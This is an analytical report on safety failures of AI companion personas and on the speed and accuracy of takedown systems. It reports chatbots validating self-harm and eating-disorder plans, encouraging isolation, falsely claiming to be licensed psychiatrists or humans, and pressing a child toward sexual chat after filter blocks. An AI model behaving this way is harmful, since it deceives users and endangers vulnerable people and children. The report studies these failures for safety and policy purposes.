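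The platform also holds some evidence that nobody has reported. In several of the test chats, a filter blocked a persona's attempt to begin a sexual scene, but the conversation continued. After one block, the persona pressed the child to move to a "private chat", though the chat was already private. A series of blocked messages on a child's account is a warning the company can act on without a complaint.

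False claims to be a doctor often involve both the card and the chat. Pennsylvania alleges in its lawsuit that a persona named "Emilie" claimed in conversation to be a licensed psychiatrist. That claim is more serious than the one on the persona's card, which read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient," according to Michigan Public (2026). That line does not mention a licence, and a fictional doctor is not unlawful in itself.

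Removing Emilie would protect people who might otherwise have found that persona, but it would leave others in place. WHYY's *Pennsylvania sues AI company* (2026) reports that the state's investigator searched for "psychiatry" and found a large number of characters. The ParentsTogether testers encountered similar claims from other personas. "Autism Therapist" said it was a real person with years of training, and "Lesbian Hotline" denied being a therapist but insisted that it was a human woman named Charlotte.

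### Harms the user does not see as harm

Some of the most worrying replies are kind ones. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) studied them mainly on Replika, an app that gives each user a companion rather than a catalogue of user-built personas. A language model played nine users with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress, an eating disorder, or the misogynist beliefs of the "incel" community. After small talk to establish a relationship, it acted out 25 risky scenarios. Another model labelled each of Replika's 1,674 replies as harmful or harmless, taking the preceding message into account.

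It labelled 15.2% of the replies harmful, rarely because they were hostile. About 91% of all replies supported or echoed the user, while only 1.4% refused something or set a boundary. Supportive replies were usually harmless, but when a simulated user said they intended to do something dangerous, 72% of the supportive replies were harmful. One user felt guilty about eating and planned to eat nothing the next day. Replika answered, "I'll support you in sticking to your plan tomorrow, no matter what." A depressed user who was withdrawing from other people got the reply, "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you."

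A person who receives such a message may feel understood and has no obvious reason to report it. A parent or doctor might recognise the danger but normally cannot see the chat. Even if one of them obtains a screenshot, it may show only a few words of reassurance, because the harm lies in what those words endorse. Dependence is even harder to document because it can build up over weeks without any single reply breaking a rule.

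Complaint counts are therefore a poor measure of this kind of harm. In three months of 2025, Chai confirmed 28 user reports about self-harm worldwide, and the companion app Nomi confirmed two. Those figures could mean that such material was rare, or that the people who saw it did not object. According to eSafety, neither company directed users to sources of help when it detected self-harm in their messages.

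Some users seek out harmful personas. Graphika found people on X and Tumblr sharing advice on how to build "ana buddies", which encourage anorexia by pretending to fast alongside the user, and harsher "ana coaches", which insult the user for eating. Outsiders can report these personas because the cards often state their purpose, but people who built them for their own use are unlikely to. Removing them is worth doing because it makes newcomers less likely to stumble on one. It does much less to stop a determined user, since Graphika's analysts easily got the same coaching from general-purpose chatbots.

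Juneja and Lomidze repeated their test on Character.AI with two popular personas, "Boyfriend" and "Arranged Girlfriend". They avoided characters such as "Alice the Bully" because these might have inflated the results. Even so, the labelling model classified 35.7% of 1,586 replies as harmful. Neither persona had an obviously harmful card that a moderator could have removed.

The exact percentages deserve caution. Humans checked 250 of the Replika exchanges and found that 86.8% of the labels were right, but a program that labelled every reply harmless would have scored about 85% on a sample with the same mix, because most replies were harmless. The scenarios were also designed to provoke failures, and real users spend much of their time on other subjects. The finding that agreement causes more trouble than hostility is more reliable than either rate, because it appeared on both platforms and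 the quoted replies illustrate it clearly.

### Three personas on the same model

In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested a therapist, a best friend and a "bully cheerleader" persona on Character.AI. Their results suggest that removing the bully, the natural choice if a moderator had to remove one, would do little to help a suicidal user.

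A language model played six users, aged 13 to 68, at two stages of a crisis. In the first, called ideation, the user had thoughts of suicide but no plan, and in the second the user was planning it. Each persona had 120 conversations of 20 turns, ten with each user at each stage. GPT-5.4 then flagged nine kinds of harmful behaviour in the conversations, such as shaming the user or helping with the plan. Liao and colleagues counted a conversation as high-intensity harm if it contained at least five flags.

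| Persona | Conversations with high-intensity harm | Flags per conversation, planning stage | Flags for shaming, ideation stage | Flags for validating harmful beliefs, planning stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapist | 92.5% | 17.9 | 0.95 | 2.32 |
| Bully | 86.7% | 19.7 | 4.60 | 2.17 |
| Best friend | 85.0% | 21.2 | 0.02 | 4.28 |

In the first column, the bully and the best friend differ by only two conversations out of 120. The persona did affect the kind of harm. The bully shamed users who had no plan. The best friend almost never shamed anyone, but it was the most likely to endorse the harmful beliefs of users at the planning stage, where it also received more flags overall than the bully.

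All three personas used the same default model on the same platform. If the fault lies in the model or the platform, removing personas one by one does not fix it, because users move to another persona that fails about as often. Liao and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data whether the model's training, the platform's instructions or the product's design caused the failures. This matters little for a takedown system, because the platform controls all three and deleting a user's persona changes none of them.

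The study's other chatbots support this reading. Grok 4.3, a general-purpose chatbot tested in its ordinary mode, produced high-intensity harm in 82.5% of conversations without any user-written persona. GPT-5.5 did so in 16.7% and Claude Sonnet 5 in 10.0%. A chatbot can therefore often produce serious harm without a harmful character card. Much lower rates are possible on the same test, though GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 were not playing characters.

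Some failures are omissions, such as not giving a hotline number, and they leave the user no offending message to report. At the ideation stage, Character.AI's personas and Replika referred the user to crisis help in only 5.4% of conversations, compared with 82.9% for the general-purpose chatbots.

The study does not prove that the shared model caused the flagged replies. It tested only three of the millions of cards on the site, and others might be much safer or much worse. It also did not run the same model with a blank card for comparison. The five-flag threshold hides differences, because one reply can receive several flags and nearly every conversation with these personas passed the threshold. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the flags but did not check how accurately GPT-5.4 applied them to the conversations.

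Replika's results depend heavily on the test method. Juneja and Lomidze found no harmful replies in their scenario on active suicidal thoughts and 6.2% in the one on passive thoughts. Liao and colleagues found high-intensity harm in 76.7% of Replika's conversations with suicidal users. Their tests had longer chats, included users who went as far as detailed plans, and used nine flags that caught behaviour a single harmful-or-harmless label could miss. The app may also have changed between the two studies. A regulator who set a pass mark with one method could not assume it meant the same under the other.

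A platform can investigate a report the same way, by replaying the reported situation ten or twenty times with the reported card and then again with a plain card on the same model. If the harm appears only with the reported card, removing that card is a sensible remedy. If it appears with both, the defect is in the product, and the complaint should go to the engineers who maintain the model as well as to the moderators. The user who emailed Character.AI in March 2025 about a persona urging suicide may have found such a defect.

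### Fiction and dark characters

Creators who object to these removals have a serious argument. Stories need murderers, abusers and bullies, and readers do not expect a publisher to withdraw a novel because its villain is cruel. Graphika reports that persona creators also label disturbing material "Dead Dove", a warning tag borrowed from fan fiction, so that people can avoid it or choose it knowingly.

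A broad definition of harm would cover a lot of ordinary fiction. ParentsTogether's list includes any discussion of kidnapping and any threat to use a weapon. One of its examples is Zoro, a swordsman from the pirate series *One Piece*, who would break the weapon rule in almost any adventure story. The groups were judging what is suitable for children, and their list would make a poor rule for adults. The crisis results also support the creators' case. If a friendly persona is as dangerous to a suicidal user as a bully, deleting bullies removes a lot of fiction and protects few people.

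The argument is much weaker for personas that depict sexualised children. Graphika found that even some members of the Reddit communities that build explicit personas thought these went too far, although contributors to a technology board on 4chan showed little concern. eSafety's definition of child sexual exploitation material covers text. Australian law includes such material when it is generated by AI, and a warning tag does not make it lawful.

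It is also weaker once the user has stopped telling a story. Rey is a heroine, and the problem arose when she advised a child about real medicine. In one of the crisis tests, the best friend persona narrated its replies in the third person, like a novel, while the user described preparations for suicide. Moderators and automated systems will sometimes misjudge such scenes, because the user may be writing a suicidal character, and interrupting would then spoil a legitimate story. But a platform can keep the villain's card available and still make the model drop the role when someone appears to be talking about their own life.

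## How long removal takes, and what happens meanwhile

Removing a persona does not help the people who have already talked to it. Their number depends on the persona's traffic, the time before the first valid report (discovery time) and the time from that report to removal (handling time). Laws and company promises mostly address handling time, but the evidence suggests that discovery usually takes much longer.

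### The arithmetic of delay

If a persona draws a steady number of chats each day, the exposure is a simple product:

chats before removal = chats per day × (discovery time + handling time)

Suppose a persona has ten chats a day, nobody reports it for 60 days, and moderators then take a week to remove it. Users will have had 670 chats with it by then. Cutting the handling time to two days would lower the total to 620, about 7% fewer. Even removing the persona as soon as it is reported would lower the total by only about 10%.

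| Discovery time | Handling time | Chats before removal, at ten a day |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 7 days | 670 |
| 60 days | 2 days | 620 |
| 30 days | 7 days | 370 |
| 1 day | 7 days | 80 |
| 1 day | 2 days | 30 |

Saving a day prevents the same number of chats whether it comes before or after the report, but when the report comes late, there are few handling days left to save. When someone reports the persona on its first day, cutting handling time from seven days to two prevents more than 60% of the chats.

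Real traffic is rarely steady. If daily chats double every ten days and the persona is discovered after 60 days, cutting handling from seven days to two prevents about 30% of the exposure, compared with 7% under steady traffic, because most of the chats happen late. If daily chats halve every ten days, 98% of the chats the persona would ever attract have happened by day 60, so faster handling prevents almost none of the exposure.

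Traffic also differs between personas, from a few hundred interactions in total for the median one on Character.AI to many millions for "Psychologist". A platform that handles reports in order of arrival can leave a busy persona online while its staff review several that hardly anyone uses. Sorting the queue by recent traffic would reduce total exposure without more staff. Some reports, such as one about a sexual image of a child, should still go first whatever the traffic.

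### Personas of real people

Jennifer Crecente's ex-boyfriend shot and killed her in Texas in 2006, when she was 18. On 2 October 2024 her father, Drew, received a Google Alert for her name, according to Futurism's *An AI Company Published a Chatbot Based on a Murdered Woman*. The alert led him to a Character.AI persona that used her name and photograph and offered to talk about video games and journalism. His brother Brian, who founded the games website Kotaku, complained publicly on X. Character.AI replied the same day that it was deleting the persona for breaking its rules on impersonation. Daily Dot (2024) reported that the persona had received 69 chats.

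The company handled the case about as fast as possible. Neither report dates the persona's creation, so the discovery time is unknown, but faster handling could have prevented few of the 69 chats, since most presumably took place before the alert. The number of chats is also a poor measure of this harm, because the persona's mere existence hurt the family. Brian Crecente asked why grieving relatives should have to report such things and hope that the company acts.

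The discovery depended on luck, because a Google Alert works only if the persona is public, Google has indexed its page, and the name is unusual enough for the result to stand out.

In March 2025 Megan Garcia, who was suing Character.AI over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III, found a persona of him on the site. Her lawyers found several more with a simple search in the app, according to *A mother suing Google and a chatbot site over her son's suicide* (Nolan, 2025). The personas used his name and picture, and one of their messages was "help me". The lawyers said users could also call a chatbot that imitated his voice. By the next day the company had removed three of the personas. A fourth still appeared in the app but produced an error message when Nolan's outlet, Fortune, tried to open a chat.

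Again the handling took about a day and the discovery time is unknown, but this time the company could have made the discovery itself. Garcia had filed her lawsuit five months earlier, so Character.AI knew her son's name and had good reason to expect that somebody would misuse it. A weekly search for his name would have limited discovery time to seven days. Character.AI told Nolan that it moderated personas proactively, using lists of blocked names that it was constantly expanding, and that users created hundreds of thousands of personas every day. Staff can't read every new card closely at that volume, but software can easily compare the names with a list.

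The third case involved living people and a much larger company. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's platforms had hosted dozens of flirtatious chatbots that imitated Taylor Swift, Scarlett Johansson and other celebrities without their permission. Users had built many of them with Meta's tools, but a Meta employee had built at least three. Meta deleted about a dozen shortly before the story ran. Celebrities have lawyers and fans who might notice an imitation, yet these personas stayed up until reporters asked about them.

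In all three cases, someone outside the company found the personas, and the company acted once the complaint was public or a journalist was asking questions. The cases are therefore weak evidence of what happens when an ordinary user files a report that gets no publicity.

### Custom GPTs in OpenAI's store

The best measurement of removal in a large catalogue of user-built chatbots comes from OpenAI's GPT Store. The store lists custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users have given a name, a description, suggested opening questions and hidden instructions. Most are tools rather than companions, but users configure and publish them much as they do personas. OpenAI reviews custom GPTs with software and human staff, and also accepts user reports.

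*GPTRACKER* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) followed the store from March to October 2024. Every two weeks, the study's software searched the store for each of the 10,000 most common English words and recorded the results. When a GPT dropped out of the results, the software visited its address to check whether it still existed. After 16 rounds, the software had recorded 755,297 GPTs.

A language model then scored each GPT's name, description and opening questions against 11 kinds of forbidden use, including fraud, malware and pornography. Two of the researchers read the 3,166 GPTs that scored above a threshold and counted one as misused only if both agreed. They found 2,051, about 0.3% of the collection. This is probably an undercount, because the threshold missed about a sixth of the violations in a sample the researchers had labelled by hand.

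On 11 September 2024, Shen and colleagues sent OpenAI a list of 1,804 misused GPTs. By the next crawl, on 25 September, 1,316 of them (73%) were gone. This was the largest batch of removals in the whole period, so the list almost certainly caused most of them, although a few builders may have withdrawn their own GPTs. The 1,316 came down within two weeks, but we can't tell how quickly because the crawls were two weeks apart. The remaining 488 were still up on 25 September, and some disappeared in later rounds.

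Discovering the GPTs had taken much longer than handling the reports. Many had been active for months before the researchers reported them, despite OpenAI's own review and its report button. If a typical one had been online for four months before it was reported, even two weeks of handling would make up only about a tenth of its time online.

One GPT, which rewrites AI-generated text to evade detection software, had about 300,000 interactions. Since the 2,051 misused GPTs averaged 361 interactions each, it accounted for roughly 40% of their total. It also ranked 18th in the world in the store's writing category. A reviewer checking the top 20 in each category would have found it without any report.

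An interaction with a misused GPT isn't always harmful. The researchers sent the builders' own opening questions to the 1,314 misused GPTs that had them. In conversations where the GPT used no extra tools, the share of questions answered ranged from 46% for hate speech to 94% for automated government decisions. The underlying model generally refused the rest. A fairer estimate of harm would therefore multiply the number of chats by the share in which the model follows the card. A platform can lower that share before anyone reports a bad card.

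The study also shows that an account's history does little to help moderators find misused GPTs. Of the 1,634 builders with a misused GPT, 1,509 (92%) had only one, so there was usually no earlier violation to alert moderators. Exceptions included one builder who made 97 in four hours.

Shen and colleagues found only five builders who made a new misused GPT after OpenAI had removed an earlier one. This is a minimum, because they could recognise a returning builder only by account, and their data ended four weeks after the largest removals, leaving little time for builders to return.

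The 73% figure is an encouraging sign of what a platform can do with a good list, but a list of 1,804 violations from security researchers is easier to process and harder to ignore than the same number of separate complaints from strangers. The researchers also judged the GPTs by their public text, so the study covers harm that a search can find. It doesn't estimate how long a GPT stays online if it looks harmless but has harmful conversations.

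### Where the time goes on social media

Larger platforms have the same imbalance between discovery and handling. Under the Digital Services Act, they must send the European Commission a record of each moderation decision, including when the content went up and when the restriction began. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) analysed about half a million of these records from 2024, covering content that five platforms had classified as illegal, and fitted a curve to each platform's records to estimate how long such content stayed online on average.

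| Platform | Estimated average time online |
|---|---|
| TikTok | 6 days |
| Facebook | 31 days |
| Instagram | 87 days |
| Snapchat | 136 days |
| YouTube | 286 days |

Most platforms also reported that they took a median of less than 24 hours to act on notices. Truong and colleagues conclude that much of the delay comes before anyone detects or flags the content. The median can be low even if some cases take very long, so one can't just subtract a day from each average. But even if handling took a full week on average, it would account for less than a quarter of the time on Facebook and about 2% on YouTube.

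The kind of content affects the delay too. On YouTube, hate speech stayed up for an estimated 12 days and copyright-infringing material for 276. TikTok removed content that endangered children after about one day, but took 54 days to remove fraud.

These figures make the platforms look faster than they are, for two reasons. The fitted curve gives too little weight to the small share of items that stayed up for a very long time. The database also contains only content that a platform eventually acted on, so an illegal video that nobody has found isn't in the average. The study also left out the more than 99% of decisions that platforms attribute to their own terms of service rather than to illegality.

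Truong and colleagues want platforms to add the date of detection or notification to each record. For personas, a useful record would contain the dates of publication, first valid report and removal, and the number of chats in each interval. Platforms already log all of this. With these records, a regulator could calculate exposure directly, and the discovery times in the Crecente and Setzer cases would be known.

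### When a fast response matters

Handling reports quickly is valuable when content spreads fast and someone reports it early. In a model from *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, removing every post about a false story 30 minutes after it appeared reduced the total number of posts by 93.8%, while removing them after four hours reduced it by 55.6%. Both figures assume that the platform can find, check and act on all the posts in that time.

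Schneider and Rizoiu (2023), in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, relate the benefit of removal to a post's half-life, the time it takes to get half of its direct responses. They cite estimates of 24 minutes on Twitter, 105 minutes on Facebook, 20 hours on Instagram, 8.8 days on YouTube and almost four months on Pinterest.

Their model treats each harmful post as the start of a chain of further posts. They fitted it to about 760,000 tweets from late 2022 on two contentious topics. For #climatescam, each post led directly to an average of 0.75 further posts, with a half-life of seven and a half minutes. Such a chain averages four posts, including the first. Removing each post after 24 hours lowers 0.75 to about 0.65, which shortens the average chain to about 2.8 posts and reduces total harm by 29%. For #americafirst, where each post led to fewer others, the reduction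 was 13%.

The result is more hopeful than the half-lives suggest because a few responses arrive long after the rest, and preventing any response also prevents everything that would have followed from it. But the model's 24 hours begin when someone posts the tweet, so it doesn't count discovery time separately. Schneider and Rizoiu also treat 24 hours as the limit under European law, although the Digital Services Act doesn't set a number of hours.

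Personas don't usually multiply in this way, because a chat with one persona doesn't create another, but the half-life is still a useful idea. For example, a pupil might build a persona to mock a classmate and post the link in a group chat. If interest halves every day and the victim reports the persona after six hours, removing it two hours later prevents 79% of the chats it would have had. Removing it 48 hours after the report prevents 21%, and removing it after a week prevents less than 1%. A handling deadline therefore matters a great deal for a persona like this, and even two days is slow.

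A persona that strangers find by searching probably has a much longer half-life, closer to that of a Pinterest post than a tweet. If its half-life were four months, removing it on day 67 would still prevent about two-thirds of its lifetime chats, so late removal would be worthwhile. Truong and colleagues found less benefit from late removal when they simulated posts spreading through a network of about 10,000 accounts. When removal took a day on average, it reduced the number of times users saw illegal posts by about 60%, but when it took more than 46 days, it had almost no effect on how much illegal content was in circulation. That finding doesn't carry over to a persona with steady traffic, because the simulated posts spread from feed to feed and soon lost their audience.

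A platform can also reduce harm while a report is pending, even if it doesn't decide the case any faster. Truong and colleagues suggest making doubtful content less visible until a moderator has assessed it. For a persona, this could mean removing it from search results and blocking new chats after a credible report. The card would remain intact, so the platform could restore the persona within seconds if the report was wrong. But anyone could hide a rival's persona for a few days by reporting it, so the platform would need to check who sent the report and what evidence came with it.

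### The same image, reported two ways

How fast a platform acts can depend on which form the reporter fills in. *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested this on X with AI-generated nude images of five women who didn't exist. The researchers checked that the faces didn't match any real person, then posted each image ten times from a set of ten new accounts. They reported 25 posts as copyright infringement and the other 25 under X's own policy against non-consensual nudity.

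X removed all 25 images in the copyright group within 25 hours, taking about 20 hours on average. It removed none of the images in the nudity group during the three weeks of the test. It temporarily suspended the five accounts in the copyright group and took no visible action against the others. Before sending any reports, the researchers had waited 10 to 12 days in the nudity group and 17 to 19 days in the copyright group, to give X a chance to find the images itself. It didn't remove any in that time.

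The test was small and covered one platform at one time. Liability was also not the only difference between the groups, since the nudity form required official identification, while the copyright form required a street address, a link to the original and a legal declaration. The threat of liability is still the most plausible explanation for a result of 25 to 0. X could lose its safe harbor by ignoring a valid copyright notice, and at the time it risked little by ignoring a report under its own policy.

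Most reports about personas are of the second kind, because impersonation, cruelty and bad advice usually violate a platform's rules rather than anyone's copyright. A family that took the photograph on a persona card could send a copyright notice instead, because the photographer normally owns the rights. But X forwards the complainant's name and address to the person who posted the image, and a platform that did the same could give those details to a stalker who built the persona.

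Copyright law doesn't guarantee fast removal everywhere either. *A Law of One's Own* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tracked web pages reported in copyright notices about intimate images, most of them commercial images by performers. Websites had removed only 4% of the pages 48 hours after the report and 47% after 61 days. Google dropped nearly all of the pages from its search results within the same 61 days.

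The sample overrepresents uncooperative websites. The notices came from Lumen, a Harvard archive of removal requests sent to companies such as Google, and people often turn to Google after a website has refused to act. Some of the websites may never have received a notice themselves. Even with that bias, the contrast with X suggests that a legal duty works best against a company that a court can easily reach. A large American persona platform would probably behave more like X than like a small site whose owner nobody can find.

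### The 48-hour rule

Since 19 May 2026, the US Take It Down Act has required online platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid report (Hindi, 2026, *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?*). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the rule, and each violation can cost a platform $53,088. The duty covers AI-generated and altered images as well as real ones, and platforms must also remove copies, according to FTC advice reprinted by the Hays Post (2026, *FTC*).

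The FTC began with warnings, and by 20 May it had sent letters urging a dozen websites to comply, Newsroom America reported. In September the agency published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), which directs people to a complaint site if a platform misses the deadline. Those complaints could provide useful data on handling times if the FTC publishes them in enough detail.

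The law applies narrowly to personas. It should apply if a creator uses a fake nude of a real woman as the persona's picture, but not if the creator uses an ordinary photograph of her and writes a definition that makes the persona talk about sex, because the picture isn't intimate and the rest is text. The personas of Jennifer Crecente and Sewell Setzer, which had ordinary portraits, also fall outside it. A platform that removed every reported nude within 48 hours could still take months to remove a persona that imitated the same woman in sexual text.

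The deadline also limits only how long a platform takes to act on a report. Li, the lead author of the X audit, told Hindi that survivors must still search for the images, document them, report them and start again when they reappear on another site. If an image has been on a persona card for 60 days before its subject finds it, the law can shorten only the few days after it is reported. The law would help more in a case like the mocked pupil's, where the victim learns of the image within hours, but most of the audience might still see it before the 48 hours ran out.

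Short deadlines also create a risk that platforms will remove too much. Germany used to require large platforms to remove obviously illegal content within 24 hours, and France passed a similar law in 2020. Truong and colleagues recount that the French Constitutional Council struck that law down because platforms would have had to judge difficult cases before a court could rule. A moderator with two days and a possible fine of $53,088 has a strong reason to delete before investigating, and Li warned Hindi that a law requiring fast removals could lead platforms to remove other material along with the abuse.

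## Wrong notices and wrongful removals

Deleting content before investigating a notice does little damage if nearly every notice is right. The best evidence on how often notices are wrong comes from copyright, because Google and a few other companies send copies of the notices they receive to the Lumen archive at Harvard.

### How many notices are wrong

Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) carried out three studies of the American system for *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*. In the first, they surveyed and interviewed nearly three dozen hosts and senders of notices. In the second, they worked with a team of law students to check by hand a random sample of 1,826 of the 108 million takedown requests in Lumen for May to October 2013. In the third, they used the same method on 1,732 requests about Google Image Search.

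In 4.2% of requests in the main sample, the sender complained about one work but targeted a different one. Software apparently generated all of these requests, and some errors came from matching common words. HBO's agent reported an episode of *New Girl* as a copy of *Girls*, and the British record industry's trade body reported a film called *The House of Usher* as the work of the singer Usher. If the rate held across the full set, senders made about 4.5 million such mistakes in six months, give or take 2.5 million. Software that searched for infringing personas by name would be prone to the same error, since a persona called "Joker" may be Batman's enemy or a boy who tells jokes.

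The reviewers also found that 28.4% of requests raised clear questions about their validity. The most common problem, in 10.6% of requests, was that the notice didn't lead to identifiable material, usually because it linked to a page listing several works. About 7.3% targeted material that was possibly fair use, the American exception that allows some unlicensed copying for purposes such as commentary and parody.

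The Image Search requests were much worse. Individuals and small businesses sent most of them, and 70.2% raised questions. One woman in Europe, in a dispute over modelling photographs of her, sent more than half of the sample. Most of her requests were about written comments that she considered defamatory or threatening, which copyright law doesn't cover. Without her requests, 36.8% still raised questions.

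Complaints about personas probably resemble the Image Search sample more than the main one, because many come from individuals with a personal grievance and no lawyer. They may also have a good reason to file a copyright notice when their complaint isn't about copyright, since copyright notices worked in the test on X and nudity reports didn't.

Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection From Small Copyright* objects that nearly all the notices studied went to Google, which helped to fund the research. It also objects that the 28.4% figure combines clerical errors with abuse, and that the reviewers counted remixes and cover versions as possible fair use, although many of these need a licence.

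Urban and colleagues accept the first point and warn against applying their figures to all notices. The point about clerical errors is also fair, since a badly addressed notice may still concern a pirated film. The 28.4% is best read as the share of requests that a person should check before acting, and the 4.2% as the share that were plainly wrong. Both figures may be too low, because in about a quarter of cases the material was gone or inaccessible, and the reviewers assumed the sender was right unless something else suggested otherwise.

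A later study of requests against Israeli websites suggests that one sender can be responsible for most misuse. According to a research summary by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, 66% of the 9,890 requests concerned damage to someone's reputation, and most of those came from a single abusive sender. A host that identified this sender would have avoided most of the bad requests. Among the real copyright requests, at least 88% identified clear infringement and 5% targeted material that was probably lawful.

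Google now receives too many reports for people to check. Van der Sar's *Google's Frozen DMCA Report Misses 3.4 Billion URLs, Raw Data Shows* counts 5.25 billion web addresses reported to Google Search between January and late November 2026. Persona platforms have a much easier task. Character.AI confirmed about 5,300 reports in three categories of harm over three months of 2025. Even if it received ten times that number in total, a moderate-sized team could read them all.

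### Deliberate abuse

YouTube classes a copyright request as abusive when its reviewers think the sender knowingly made a false claim of ownership. YouTube describes four common kinds of abuser in its transparency report for July to December 2023. Impersonators use a false name or email address. Reputation managers use copyright to remove videos they consider defamatory. Competitors report legitimate videos by their rivals, and "backdaters" pretend to have made something before its real author did.

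Backdating can also hide news. In 2022 Shreya Tewari, a researcher at Lumen, described more than 30,000 notices that appeared to belong to an organised campaign. The senders copied articles, posted the copies under earlier dates and then reported the originals as infringements. False notices can also be used for extortion. In 2019 YouTube sued a Nebraska man, alleging that he had sent false notices against makers of *Minecraft* videos and demanded money to withdraw them. He apologised and agreed to pay $25,000.

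A case from October 2026 shows how little effort a false claim can take. *How an AI Content Mill Put a Real Musician Through Copyright Hell* (Gault, 2026) reports that YouTube removed Samantha Shokin's recording of a public-domain Bulgarian folk song after a company called Media Nov Records claimed to own the recording. Gault says the company runs 500 YouTube channels full of AI-generated material. Shokin filed two counter-notices. YouTube refused both, finding it "unclear to us whether you have a valid reason", and told her to contact the claimant, who didn't answer. According to Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026), Media Nov dropped the claim within minutes of an email from Gault's publication, saying that the video had earned no revenue and had no views, although it had 125,000 views.

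### Why the penalty rarely works

Section 512 makes senders liable for knowingly false notices, but very few pay, partly because it is hard to show that a sender knew the notice was false. A federal appeals court held in *Rossi v. MPAA* (2004) that a sender needs only a sincere belief that the material infringes, not a full investigation. In *Lenz v. Universal*, the same court required senders to consider fair use first, but again judged them only by what they actually believed.

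The available damages also favor copyright owners. A copyright owner can claim up to $150,000 for each infringed work without proving any loss, while the victim of a false notice can recover only proven damages and costs. Someone who loses a free fan persona for two weeks has almost no financial loss to prove. Hosts can also sue over false notices, but several that Urban and colleagues interviewed thought the standard of proof was too high and the likely award too small.

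Some lawsuits over false notices do succeed. In 2004 a court found that Diebold, a voting machine maker, had misrepresented its copyright claims against people who published embarrassing internal documents. But those people had lawyers and knew who had sent the notices. A persona creator may have nobody to sue if the sender used a fake name and a disposable email address.

### Why hosts delete

A host that receives a doubtful complaint can compare two costs. Let *p* be the probability that the complaint is valid, *L* the host's expected loss if it keeps unlawful material, and *v* the value of the persona to the host. Keeping the persona costs *pL* on average and deleting it costs *v*, so deletion is cheaper whenever

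p > v / L

If a persona is worth $10 to the platform and keeping an infringing one would cost the platform $10,000, deletion is cheaper even when the complaint has only a 1 in 900 chance of being right. This calculation does not include the creator's loss.

The formula also predicts that companies will neglect complaints when *L* is small, as it is for most American complaints outside copyright. A company may therefore delete lawful fan fiction but leave up a cruel imitation of a private person.

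Most hosts interviewed by Urban and colleagues said they removed material when they were unsure. Four removed everything anyone reported. One host with a careful review board described each refusal as "betting the company". Hosts with loyal communities and a manageable number of notices were more willing to refuse, partly because deleting too much would lose them users' goodwill. In the formula, goodwill raises *v*.

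Reddit removed 55% of the items that copyright owners reported in the first half of 2026, according to Van der Sar in *Reddit's Copyright Removals Rise as Repeat Infringer Bans Drop*. A large host can therefore leave nearly half of the reported material online, though we can't tell from this figure alone whether Reddit made the right choices.

Researchers have also tested hosts with complaints they knew to be false. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society summarises three of these experiments:

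- In 2004 Sjoera Nas of the Dutch group Bits of Freedom posted a famous nineteenth-century political essay through ten Dutch internet providers, then complained under another identity that it infringed copyright. Seven of the ten removed it, although its copyright had expired long before.
- Christian Ahlert and colleagues at Oxford did the same with a passage on press freedom from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, using one British and one American provider. The British provider removed it without question. The American one first asked for the formal statements that section 512 requires, including the one under penalty of perjury.
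- In 2011 Rishabh Dara sent increasingly unreasonable requests to Indian hosts. Some removed material on the basis of plainly invalid claims, and some even removed material that he hadn't complained about.

These experiments are old and very small, and today's large platforms have more staff and better tools. But they show that a host may fail to notice even an absurd claim. The Oxford result suggests that a formal declaration discourages casual liars, though a comparison of two companies can't establish that.

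### Making wrongful deletion cost something

Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec tested a remedy in a laboratory experiment. A creator who thought a removal was wrong could take the case to an independent body after paying a deposit. If the creator won, the deposit was returned and the platform paid for the case. According to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, this arrangement discouraged blanket removal, led more creators to object, and significantly increased the number of correct decisions.

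The formula above shows where such a fee would matter. Suppose the platform pays $500 whenever a creator successfully challenges a wrongful deletion, and a third of wronged creators do so. In the earlier example, the probability at which deletion becomes the cheaper choice rises from 0.1% to about 1.7%, which is still very low because the fee is tiny beside a possible loss of $10,000. If the possible loss is only $500, the same fee raises the threshold from 2% to more than 25%. The fee would therefore discourage wrongful deletions most when complaints concern impersonation or broken platform rules, and much less when they concern copyright, unless lawmakers also reduced the damages that hosts fear.

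The experiment used volunteers playing a game, not companies with lawyers, so the size of the effect on a real platform is unknown. A deposit would also put off teenagers and hobbyists, who write many personas and earn nothing from them. Under the gentler version in the European Union's Digital Services Act, the platform pays the fees when an out-of-court body decides in a user's favour, and a user who loses in good faith doesn't have to pay the platform's costs.

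### Why few people object

The largest set of figures on disputes comes from YouTube, which has two main routes for copyright complaints. Content ID automatically compares uploaded videos with files supplied by approved copyright owners, who usually choose to take the advertising revenue and leave the video up. Anyone can use the public web form to ask for a removal. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* gives these figures for the year:

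| | Content ID | Public web form |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright owners who used it | 4,454 | 295,531 |
| Claims or removals | 2.5 billion claims | about 2.7 million removals |
| Share that uploaders contested | 0.51% | 9.9% |

Uploaders disputed 12.8 million Content ID claims and won 67% of the disputes. Of those who lost and appealed, 75% won the appeal. Only 10,698 claims reached a counter-notice, and fewer than 1% of these led to a lawsuit.

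A low rate of disputes could mean that nearly all claims are correct, or that people don't bother to dispute wrong ones. The digital rights group EFF, responding to similar figures for 2021, argued that users have neither the time nor the money to press YouTube for improvements and can't realistically go elsewhere. The high success rate of disputes is ambiguous too, because an uploader also wins when the claimant fails to reply within 30 days. About 8.7 million claims ended in the uploader's favour in 2025, but nobody knows how many wrong claims went undisputed.

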